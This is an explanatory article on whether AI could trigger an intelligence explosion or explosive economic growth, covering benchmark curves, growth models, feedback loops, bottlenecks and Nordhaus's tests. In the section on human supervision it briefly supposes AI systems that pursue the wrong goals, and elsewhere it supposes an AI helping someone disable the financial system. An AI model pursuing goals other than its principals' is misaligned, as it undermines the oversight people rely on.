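The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026 to 30.2% in July (Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% in September (GPT-6 Astra), according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. At 14 points a year, Epoch's index would rise by about seven points in the same six months.

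Part of the explanation is that a test score stays between 0% and 100%. Suppose that steady progress triples a system's odds of success every month, starting from 1 to 199. Its monthly scores would be 0.5%, 1.5%, 4%, 12%, 29%, 55%, 79% and 92%. The system seems nearly useless for the first three months, and by the sixth it can do more than half of the test, even though its odds grew at the same rate throughout.

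The ARC-AGI-3 scores look much like this. Expressed as odds, they rose about 86-fold in the four months or so to 24 July, roughly tripling every month. They then rose almost fourfold in the six weeks to 3 September, a slightly slower pace. Three scores are too few to establish a law, and tripling every month is very fast. But the odds don't show a sudden break within those six months, although the percentages seem to.

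Epoch AI notes that tests tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems get close to full marks. Its index combines the tests, so that harder ones can still separate models when easier ones no longer do. A leap on one test therefore has a limited effect on the total. This makes the index better for tracking general progress, but the average could hide a sudden gain in one important skill.

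A score can also jump without any change in the model. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and, on the same day, 99.9% for the same model with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Only the 62.7% score is comparable with the earlier scores.

### How the scale shapes the curve

Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds that one beats the other. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year improves its odds against an unchanging opponent by a third each year. Its progress is linear in Elo but exponential in the basic measure, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

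Epoch's index has the same weakness. The forum post *General capability* compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The spacing of the scores comes from modelling assumptions, so a different scale could make the 90% acceleration larger or smaller.

If capability jumps from one level to another, the jump appears on every scale that distinguishes the two levels. If progress suddenly doubles in pace, the slope just after the change is twice the slope just before it on any smooth scale. But stretching or compressing the scale can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. Epoch has to estimate slopes over months or years rather than right at the change, so its comparison of slopes before and after a sudden change also depends on the choice of scale.

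Even a finite-time singularity can come from the choice of measure. Ord's example is the average time between failures. Suppose that a system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month:

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows a hyperbola with *B* = 1, the same curve as Kremer's population model, even though the system has only gone from making a few mistakes to making none. Changing from Elo ratings to odds couldn't remove a singularity this way, because if either grows without limit, so does the other.

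Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures. If it shot up towards infinity, AI systems would have become perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, however long the task. They might still be unable to keep learning from experience or to learn from a few examples, abilities those tests don't measure.

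## Theory: growth models in which AI does the research

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design even better machines. In a passage that Ord quotes, Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

But a chain of ever better machines can also level off. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Good's argument needs a reason to think the gains won't shrink like this. Growth theory helps assess whether they will by comparing how much research each improvement adds with how much harder it makes the next one.

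### Putting AI into the research equation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) modelled an economy in which machines do the research. They replaced the labour in Charles Jones's research equation with capital, which an economy can increase by investing more.

More recent models apply the equation to AI itself. In the version that Ord sets out, *A* stands for algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing power an AI system needs to reach a given capability. AI systems supply all the research labour:

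$$L = CA$$

Here *C* is the computing power that goes into AI research. Doubling it lets twice as many AI researchers work at once, and so does halving the computing power that each of them needs. Putting this into the research equation and dividing by *A* gives

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

With *C* fixed, this is Roodman's formula with

$$B = \lambda - \beta$$

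A 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the AI workforce, which speeds up research by about λ%. The same gain makes further ideas harder to find, which slows research by about β%. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. In Aghion and colleagues' simplest equation, λ is one, so progress accelerates only if β is below one.

Automating research might change β itself. Ideas get harder to find partly because people have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. Aghion and colleagues point out that this may not hold back an AI system that can absorb far more knowledge than a person. But if the easy discoveries have already been made, even a better researcher would have only the harder ones left to find. So estimates of β from human research could be too high for AI, but β would not necessarily fall below λ.

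Ord notes that these equations describe an explosion in labour more than one in intelligence. In them, researchers can become cheaper and more numerous, but not cleverer. AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### Three outcomes from the same starting speed

The computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, according to an estimate cited by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. That means efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Suppose AI takes over all the research while efficiency is growing at this rate, the handover doesn't change the pace at first, and computing power stays fixed. What happens next depends on *B*:

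| Years after the handover | Efficiency if *B* = −0.2 | Efficiency if *B* = 0 | Efficiency if *B* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |

With *B* = 0.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. The first four take 7.1, 6.2, 5.4 and 4.7 months. The growth rate doubles after about 2.3 years, and the singularity comes after about 4.5 years. At the end of the first year, though, efficiency is only 15% higher than on the old trend.

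With *B* = 1, the first doubling takes five and a half months and the singularity comes after about 0.9 years. With *B* = −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, but efficiency is still rising by about 41% a year after ten years.

### Why the threshold can be hard to see

Moving *B* from just below 0 to just above it changes the eventual outcome completely but barely changes the first year. Efficiency rises 2.9-fold in that year with *B* = −0.05 and 3.1-fold with *B* = 0.05. After five years, efficiency would be growing about 2.4-fold a year in the first case and 4.6-fold in the second, where the singularity would still be 13 years away.

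The handover would probably be gradual too. Suppose AI systems can replace human researchers perfectly and currently supply a share *w* of the research labour. A 1% gain in efficiency then adds only *w*% to research labour, so the exponent at that moment is λ*w* − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the exponent rises continuously as AI's share grows, crossing zero at 80% and reaching 0.2 at 100%.

Progress could still jump if AI suddenly supplied far more research labour than people had. Suppose the new workforce makes research ten times as fast on the first day. With *B* = 0.2, efficiency rises 2.7-fold in the first month and reaches the singularity after five and a half months. With *B* = −0.2, it rises 2.3-fold in the first month, and then its growth gradually slows, returning to the old rate after about four years. By then, unless it hits some limit first, efficiency has risen 100,000-fold, compared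 with 90-fold if growth had stayed at the old rate.

The growth rate therefore jumps by the same amount in both cases, but only one of them is explosive. During the first month, it would be hard to tell which was happening. Ord makes a similar point about safety, arguing that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress even without further acceleration.

Growing computing power can also accelerate AI progress. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. If the computing power used for research kept growing at that rate, with λ = 1 and β = 1.2, the growth rate of efficiency would more than double in the first year after the handover, even though *B* is −0.2. It would eventually settle at five times the growth rate of computing power. Progress would slow again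 if computing power stopped growing, so an acceleration in AI progress doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself.

### When machines also make the machines

Computing power doesn't have to stay fixed, because machines can help produce more machines. In an ordinary economy, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains, since there are only so many people to work with them. If machines did every job, including building and running other machines, doubling their number would double output. With *K* for the number of machines, Aghion and colleagues write output as *AK*, where *A* is again the technology of the whole economy. If people invest a share *i* of output in new machines and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, then

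$$\text{growth rate of output} = g + iA - d$$

where *g* is the growth rate of technology. As with Trammell and Korinek's robots, growth is exponential if technology stays fixed and accelerates if technology improves.

An economy with every job in production automated might produce 30 cents of output a year from each dollar's worth of machines. If people invest a quarter of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and technology improves by 2% a year, output grows by 4.5% in the first year. Growth reaches 12% after 35 years, when technology has doubled, 27% after 70 years, and 57% after 105. The growth rate rises without limit, but output never becomes infinite. Even with production fully automated, reinvesting output in machines can by itself take a century to produce very fast growth.

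Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Their example is an economy in which machines do all the research. More technology raises output, some of that output is invested in more machines, and the machines develop more technology. If β is below one, growth accelerates fast enough to reach a singularity, even if people still do the production work.

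Aghion and colleagues read the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as predicting a Type II singularity, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, as predicting Type I. The type may matter less to an observer than the speed of the explosion. A Type I explosion in which technology improved by 50% a year would look far more abrupt than a Type II explosion with *B* close to zero.

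A Type II explosion doesn't necessarily require machines to do everything. Suppose they do a share *u* of the tasks in production and a share *v* of the tasks in research. If better technology raises output in proportion, the condition that Aghion and colleagues give becomes, in the notation used here,

$$v > \beta(1-u)$$

If β is 3, Jones's estimate for the whole economy, automating the same share of research and goods production would lead to a singularity once that share passed three-quarters. If β is 1, the share would only have to pass half. These thresholds assume that more machine work can make up for scarce human work without severe bottlenecks.

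This condition holds, but its original proof contained a mistake. In a margin note on the published chapter by Aghion and colleagues, Charles Jones writes that the proof's last step is wrong and credits the economist Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof. Jones also links to another proof, which he calls elegant, by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

An explosion in AI capability might not spread to the rest of the economy. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI system whose productivity at mental work goes to infinity. Output becomes infinite only if the system can also keep improving productivity at physical work. If physical laws limit that productivity and the physical work is essential, output stays finite.

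Very fast innovation could also reduce the incentive to innovate. Aghion and colleagues sketch an economy in which each invention makes the previous one obsolete and takes two steps, the first done by machines and the second by people. As machines speed up the first step, each invention earns profits for less time, so firms have less reason to pay for the human step. In the extreme case, they stop paying for it and growth tapers off. This argument applies only while inventions still need human work.

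### Several loops at once

Davidson and colleagues combine these loops in a model with separate research on AI algorithms, computing hardware and the technology used elsewhere in the economy. Each kind of research can speed up the others through AI. If a dollar spent on running AI eventually yields more than a dollar of output, growth is explosive, meaning it approaches infinity at a finite date.

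A simplified version shows how the condition works. AI labour depends on the number and quality of chips and the efficiency of the software. Suppose 1% more AI labour eventually makes chips 0.6% better and software 0.1% better, and raises output enough to pay for 0.2% more chips. Together, these effects add 0.9% to AI labour, which then adds another 0.81%, then 0.73%, and so on. The total gain is 10%, ten times the original, although no single loop is strong. If the three effects added up to more than 1%, each round would be larger than the one before and the total would have no limit.

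To check whether the real economy could meet the condition, Davidson and colleagues needed labour's share of income, the share of tasks that AI does, and the degree to which ideas get harder to find in each field, which they took from existing studies of research productivity. They calculate that if AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, growth becomes explosive once that share reaches 13%.

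This is so much lower than three-quarters mainly because of computing hardware. Ideas for better hardware have become harder to find, but much more slowly than ideas in other fields. By their estimate, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring an explosion closer as automating a task in producing final goods.

Growth also rises unevenly as automation approaches the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, and automating 13% would make growth explosive. In the simplified version, the strength of the combined loops is proportional to the share of tasks automated. If the loops turn each 1% gain in AI labour into exactly another 1% when AI does 13% of the tasks, an initial 1% gain eventually grows to 1.4% when AI does 4% of the tasks, 2.6% at 8% and 13% at 12%. Steady progress in automation could therefore have modest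 effects for a long time and then very large ones.

But passing the threshold doesn't mean an explosion is imminent. Davidson and colleagues say that if the loops are only just strong enough, output may take "many decades" to reach infinity. In the single-loop formula, for example, if efficiency starts by tripling each year and *B* is 0.01, the growth rate takes about 45 years to double, and the singularity comes after about 91.

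At the other extreme, one of their illustrative calculations puts the singularity within six years if AI does all software research and a small fraction of the work elsewhere. Both this figure and the 13% assume that human tasks never become severe bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but they show that automating new tasks quickly enough could overcome them.

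### How long one trip round the loop takes

Like Roodman's formula, all these equations assume that each tiny gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, build and often train an improved system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Ord retells an early example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. Suppose AI researchers take over the work behind these doublings, and each doubling makes them think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many fit into four years. This is the *B* = 1 hyperbola again, but here it comes from a feedback loop in which each cycle takes half as long as the last. As Ord notes, the real trend needed ever more researchers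 and money, and manufacturers can't bring out new chips arbitrarily fast.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed-up doesn't have to be exponential. If the first generation takes two years and the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations together take about 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the first hundred take about ten years, the first million take about 29, and the total grows without limit.

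Ord turns this into a theorem. An AI system that improves in separate steps reaches a singularity if, and only if, two things are true:

$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

*T*ₙ is the generation time, which is how long the *n*th trip takes, and Δ*A*ₙ is the gain from that trip. If generation times have some minimum above zero, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large the gains are. A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. The gains can even shrink, as long as they add up without limit.

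So how a loop behaves at infinity is a poor guide to how dramatic it would be. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. This loop has no singularity because its generation times shrink too slowly. Yet if *A* starts at 1, it grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with more than 600 digits, all in just over two units of time. In another example, the generation times shrink slightly faster and each generation adds only 1/*n* to *A*. That loop has a singularity, but *A* takes more than 12,000 generations to increase by 10.

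A fixed generation time can slow growth considerably early on. Suppose efficiency starts out tripling each year and *B* = 1 (with λ = 1 and β = 0), but improvements reach the AI researchers only every six months. After a year, efficiency has risen about 4.5-fold, whereas the continuous formula has already reached infinity. After 18 months it has risen 53-fold, and after two years about 200 trillion-fold. The delay removes the singularity and postpones the explosive growth by about a year. In the fourth half-year, efficiency doubles roughly every four days, although the generation time is still six months. This is why Ord warns against treating a falling doubling time as a sign of a coming singularity.

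### Faster growth, a new steady pace and a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI systems can redesign some of the software around a model in seconds, but improving the training of a model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so on their own they probably run out of improvements quickly. The slower loops can speed up, but each probably has a minimum time.

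He therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. It would start from the exponential growth that human researchers produce. As AI did more of the research, generation times would fall and the growth rate would climb. Once generation times couldn't fall any further, growth would become exponential again at a much faster rate, provided each generation still improved AI by the same percentage. Eventually the improvements would run out and capability would level off.

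For example, suppose each generation doubles efficiency. The first takes a year, and each later one takes 25% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of two months. Growth accelerates for about three and a half years, during which efficiency rises 128-fold. After that, efficiency doubles every two months, or rises 64-fold a year. Without the minimum, the singularity would have come after four years. The two paths are identical until about six months before that date, so until then nobody could use efficiency figures alone to tell which path they were on.

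Measurements of AI progress can't show in general whether it will reach a singularity, because that depends on what happens at levels of capability nobody has reached yet. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord points out that the growth rate could keep rising by ten percentage points a month forever without reaching a singularity. Information about the feedback loop would help more, and he suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

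The height of the plateau is just as uncertain. Progress might stop at the limits of what any mind could do with the available energy and computing power, but it could also stop much earlier. Ord mentions the limits of silicon chips, neural networks (the kind of program behind today's AI) and training data. Two explosions with the same early growth could therefore end at very different levels of capability.

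## Theory and tests: tasks and inputs that hold growth back

Most models in which AI does the research assume that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. If it can't, one scarce input can hold back growth even when the others are plentiful. Economists who expect AI to raise growth only gradually rely mainly on this possibility. How much it matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

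### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, and people produce one unit of each. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, total output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{\text{average of } 1/y_i}$$

where *y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*. The average speed of a journey follows the same rule when its legs are equally long. A train that covered half the distance instantly would halve the journey time and so double the average speed, but no train could do better without speeding up the other half.

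Now let machines produce unlimited amounts of a share *a* of the tasks. For those tasks 1/*y* is zero, and for the others it is still one, so the average is 1 − *a* and

$$Y = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

With half the tasks automated, output at most doubles. With 90% it rises at most tenfold, and with 99% a hundredfold.

This ceiling assumes that nobody moves to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, let the freed workers and equipment move. If machines take over 90% of the tasks, each remaining task then gets ten times as many workers, and output rises a hundredfold. A lower elasticity, on the other hand, brings the ceiling down sharply:

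| Tasks with unlimited output | Elasticity 0.5, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.3, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times | 10,000 times |

Charles Jones and his co-author Christopher Tonetti give a version that works with national accounts. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), the largest possible gain when nobody moves is

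$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where *s* is the share of GDP that now pays for the automated tasks and σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti put work that a person could do remotely on a computer at about a third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of it would raise output by 50% with σ = 0.5, but by only 18% with their preferred value of 0.3. (Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises a later article by Jones, gives 19%, and so does the formula.) With σ = 0.75, output would more than triple.

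Computers offer some evidence that the elasticity is below one. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The share fell because the price of computing dropped faster than its use grew.

Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of such studies with an average of 0.3. They argue that these estimates are too high for substitution between tasks, because they include cases where a firm moves a task from workers to machines. That argument is sound and makes the table's low ceilings more plausible than its high ones.

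### Why so much depends on the last tasks

A ceiling limits how far output can rise, not how quickly. If AI automated 90% of tasks in one year, output could rise tenfold that year and then stop rising. Most economists expect automation to take much longer, in which case the path of growth depends on which tasks are automated first and when.

Suppose machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, with an elasticity of 0.5 and no workers moving to other tasks. Output grows by about 1% in the first year, by 2% a year after 50 years and by 10% a year after 90. Output doubles in the 99th year. This is Roodman's hyperbola with *B* = 1, and the singularity comes when machines take over the last task. If machines instead take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth stays at about 1% a year forever. After 20 years, output has risen by 25% in the first case and by 22% in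 the second, so an observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

Real machines have limited output. If they were 1,000 times as productive as people at every automated task, output would be about 91 times its original level with 99% of tasks automated and 1,000 times with all of them. Automating the last 1% would therefore multiply output by 11. If that took 50 years, output would grow by about 5% a year. If the last tasks all needed the same thing, such as a good general-purpose robot, most of the gain could come within a few years of its arrival.

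A bottleneck can keep growth slow for decades and then make it abrupt. Erdil and Besiroglu find that when machines take over tasks at a constant rate, a lower elasticity of substitution between tasks means that more of the growth comes near the end. In the Asterisk debate with Matt Clancy, Besiroglu argues that severe bottlenecks would delay explosive growth more than prevent it, because productivity gains would accumulate until the bottlenecks were removed. This argument holds only if machines can eventually do the last remaining tasks.

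### Cost disease

The economist William Baumol noticed what is now called cost disease: activities whose productivity hardly improves take up a growing share of spending as other things get cheaper. If machines raise the output of half the tasks a hundredfold in the economy with an elasticity of 0.5, total output almost doubles. Spending on the machine-made half falls from 50% of the total to 1%, and a further tenfold improvement in the machines adds less than 1% to output.

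Aghion, Jones and Jones showed how cost disease could keep growth steady while machines take over nearly all tasks. Better machines make automated work cheaper, which reduces capital's share of income, while automating more tasks increases it. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the two effects can balance.

With an elasticity of 0.5, free movement of workers and unlimited machine output, output is inversely proportional to the square of the share of tasks left to people. If that share shrinks by 1% a year, output grows by about 2% a year. Starting from no automation, machines would do 90% of tasks after 230 years and 99% after 460, and the growth rate would stay the same throughout. This would explain how the United States could automate so much work in the twentieth century and still grow at about 2% a year.

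Clancy applies the idea to research. Suppose every invention requires a long list of tasks, all of them essential. If machines do half of them almost instantly, the invention still arrives no sooner, because the other half takes as long as before. If the displaced researchers retrain for the remaining tasks, those tasks have twice the staff and progress is twice as fast. But if machines take over only 1% of the tasks each year, and each task needs 1% more work each year because ideas get harder to find, the two effects cancel out and growth stays constant.

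### Jones and Tonetti's projections

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure these forces and project them forward. In their model, either people or machines can do any task, and a firm switches to machines once they become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people do. Each step of automation is therefore smooth as long as machines get cheaper gradually. An AI system that could suddenly do a task at a hundredth of the old cost would make productivity jump.

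No statistical office counts how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list essential tasks in American business and judge which ones machines did in each decade. By its count, machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. From these figures and the national accounts, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at the tasks each did. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

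All these results depend on the AI tool's count, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half as high, the 3.6 points fall to 0.1. The results have also changed between versions. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation, and Jones and Tonetti warn in the March draft that its numbers may change.

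Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which automation speeds up the discovery of ideas, which leads to more automation. In their first scenario, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. For the next 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if people keep 3% of tasks it falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

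In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The growth rate jumps from 2% to 4.2% only because Jones and Tonetti assume the faster improvement from the start, and it changes continuously after that. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the slides of a talk he gave in May, says "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" of a newer run in which growth reaches 13%.

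The pace depends on numbers that nobody knows well. In one variant of the first scenario, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth eventually settles at 19% a year. That figure depends on a measure of how strongly gains feed back into further gains, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.95. By their formula, 0.90 would give 9% and 0.98 would give 49%.

In a blog reply, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect AI systems that can learn many kinds of task. It expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour by about 2030. After that, the weak links would be things like energy, and the elasticity for human work would no longer matter. The post describes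 the disagreement fairly, but its main evidence for such rapid progress is METR's chart of computer tasks, which doesn't measure physical work.

Weak links can also make harm more abrupt than benefit, as Jones warns in a working paper with the same title as his talk. With an elasticity of 0.5, making a tenth of all tasks ten times as productive raises total output by 10%, but cutting those tasks to a tenth of their output nearly halves the total. An AI system that helped someone disable the financial system could therefore do damage in days, while other tasks still held back the gains from better AI.

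### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson and colleagues argue that automating new tasks fast enough can offset the drag from scarce human work. Under the formula for workers who move, output growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks each year if the elasticity is 0.5, or 17% if it is 0.3. Those rates are seven to ten times what Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950, and three to four times the 4.2% they estimate for the computer industry. At 12% a year, the share of tasks left to people would fall from 19% to 1% in a little over two decades, and output would rise about 360-fold.

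So explosive growth is still possible with a low elasticity, but it requires faster automation. The calculation is generous to Davidson and colleagues, since it assumes that machines produce as much of every automated task as anyone wants and that displaced workers can do any of the remaining tasks.

### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) identifies economic statistics that should start to move before a singularity. In its model, information technology improves quickly and everything else improves slowly. Growth accelerates without limit only if the elasticity of substitution in production is above one, so that information can replace labour and materials. With an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

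He checked consumer spending and then six indicators from production, all for the United States:

| What would point to a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share of their money on goods whose prices fall fastest | No. The share fell slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year |
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Unclear. It was close to one |
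| Productivity growth rising | No. It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No. The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information technology a rising share of all capital | Yes, mainly because of software and other intellectual property |
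| Productivity speeding up in other industries, in case statisticians had missed gains from information technology | No |

Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends in a straight line. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives 80% of income. He estimated that capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information technology would take more than a century to make up 80% of the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

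Jones and Tonetti cite newer estimates of the elasticity, from about 0.3 to 0.7, which look less favourable to a singularity than the earlier ones. They also put capital's share of private business income at 42% in 2023, up from 33% in 2000. At the pace Nordhaus used, that share would reach 80% in about 2104, which is close to his original date.

Productivity growth may have picked up. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. His estimate rests partly on revised job figures, which showed that employers added only 181,000 jobs that year, while output kept growing. The estimate covers a single year, and it measures output per unit of labour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment.

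Investment has changed most. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasters expect about twice that in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). This spending should raise information technology's share of the capital stock, which is one of Nordhaus's positive signs. But it is based on what the firms expect to earn and doesn't measure what the equipment has added to output. Computers' share of income was still falling in the data Jones and Tonetti use.

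Nordhaus's tests extend trends in a straight line, which is a poor way to date an event that people expect to come from acceleration. His indicators can also miss an explosion entirely. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's computer scenario, growth explodes even though capital's share of income stays near 37% and the elasticity between tasks is only 0.3. This can happen because machines keep taking over new tasks, whereas Nordhaus's model has a fixed relationship between capital and labour. His negative results are reasonable evidence that no explosion was under way in 2017, but they provide little evidence of how much warning there would be.

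### Regulation, resources and time

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine arguments against expecting explosive growth (30% a year). They think most of the obstacles described are unlikely to prevent it on their own if AI can replace people at most work. They still put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even.

**Regulation.** Clancy points out that drugs need clinical trials, buildings need planning permission, and doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. Governments could rewrite these rules for AI, but democracies do so slowly. Besiroglu replies that AI would be so valuable that people would have strong reasons to remove or evade restrictions. The cost of training a given model also falls by about 60% a year, so controlling training would soon require extraordinary surveillance.

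The review's historical example is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers carried both abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s, until the government gave up. The example shows how hard it is to keep a technology inside one country, but it isn't evidence that licensing rules fail to slow its use at home. A rule that kept AI out of a profession for 20 years could also make the eventual change more abrupt, because all the delayed gains would become available at once when the rule ended.

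**Land, energy and equipment.** Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Even without better efficiency, they think output could grow roughly a hundredfold before running out of either, which would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth. These limits would therefore stop explosive growth only after it had begun. How fast people can build is a tighter constraint. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%, half the rate explosive growth would require.

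Computing power could be scarce too. The review estimates that hardware able to do the work of one person would cost about $15,000, using a middling estimate of how much computation a brain does. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow explosively without any new technology. If brains do ten times as much computation, such growth probably wouldn't be possible at 2023 prices. All the world's computers at the time had enough capacity to do the work of perhaps 100 million people, fewer than the American labour force.

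**Experiments.** Some research has to wait for diseases to progress or rockets to be built. If a project needs two years of thinking and eight years of waiting for results, making the thinking instant only cuts the total from ten years to eight. Besiroglu thinks AI could also shorten the wait by running many experiments in parallel, designing each to reveal more, and replacing some with simulations. Clancy finds this speculative. These methods would probably work better for rocket engines, which engineers can test side by side, than for a drug whose side effects take ten years to appear.

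**Slow adoption.** The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a power source in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Electric lighting and personal computers each took 30 years to reach half of households. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI would take at most about 30 to 40 years to go from its first noticeable effect on growth to full automation. If output rose 10,000-fold over the whole transition, growth would still average 30% a year over 35 years, or about 12% a year over 80 years.

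**Human supervision.** Companies may not trust AI systems to act alone, because the systems make things up or pursue the wrong goals. If people had to check every important decision, nobody could automate those checks. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the checks could prevent explosive growth if they left a quarter of all tasks to people and the elasticity was about a third. By their formula, output would then rise only eightfold in total.

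### Why Clancy and Besiroglu still disagree

In 2023, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that AI able to do most or all human work would raise growth at least tenfold for a decade or more. Clancy, who gave 10% to 20%, expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to hold growth back, with materials scarce in one industry, data scarce in another and permission hard to get in a third. He doesn't think any single obstacle would be enough to prevent such growth. Industries without these bottlenecks might improve explosively, but their products would become cheap and make up little of GDP, as cost disease predicts.

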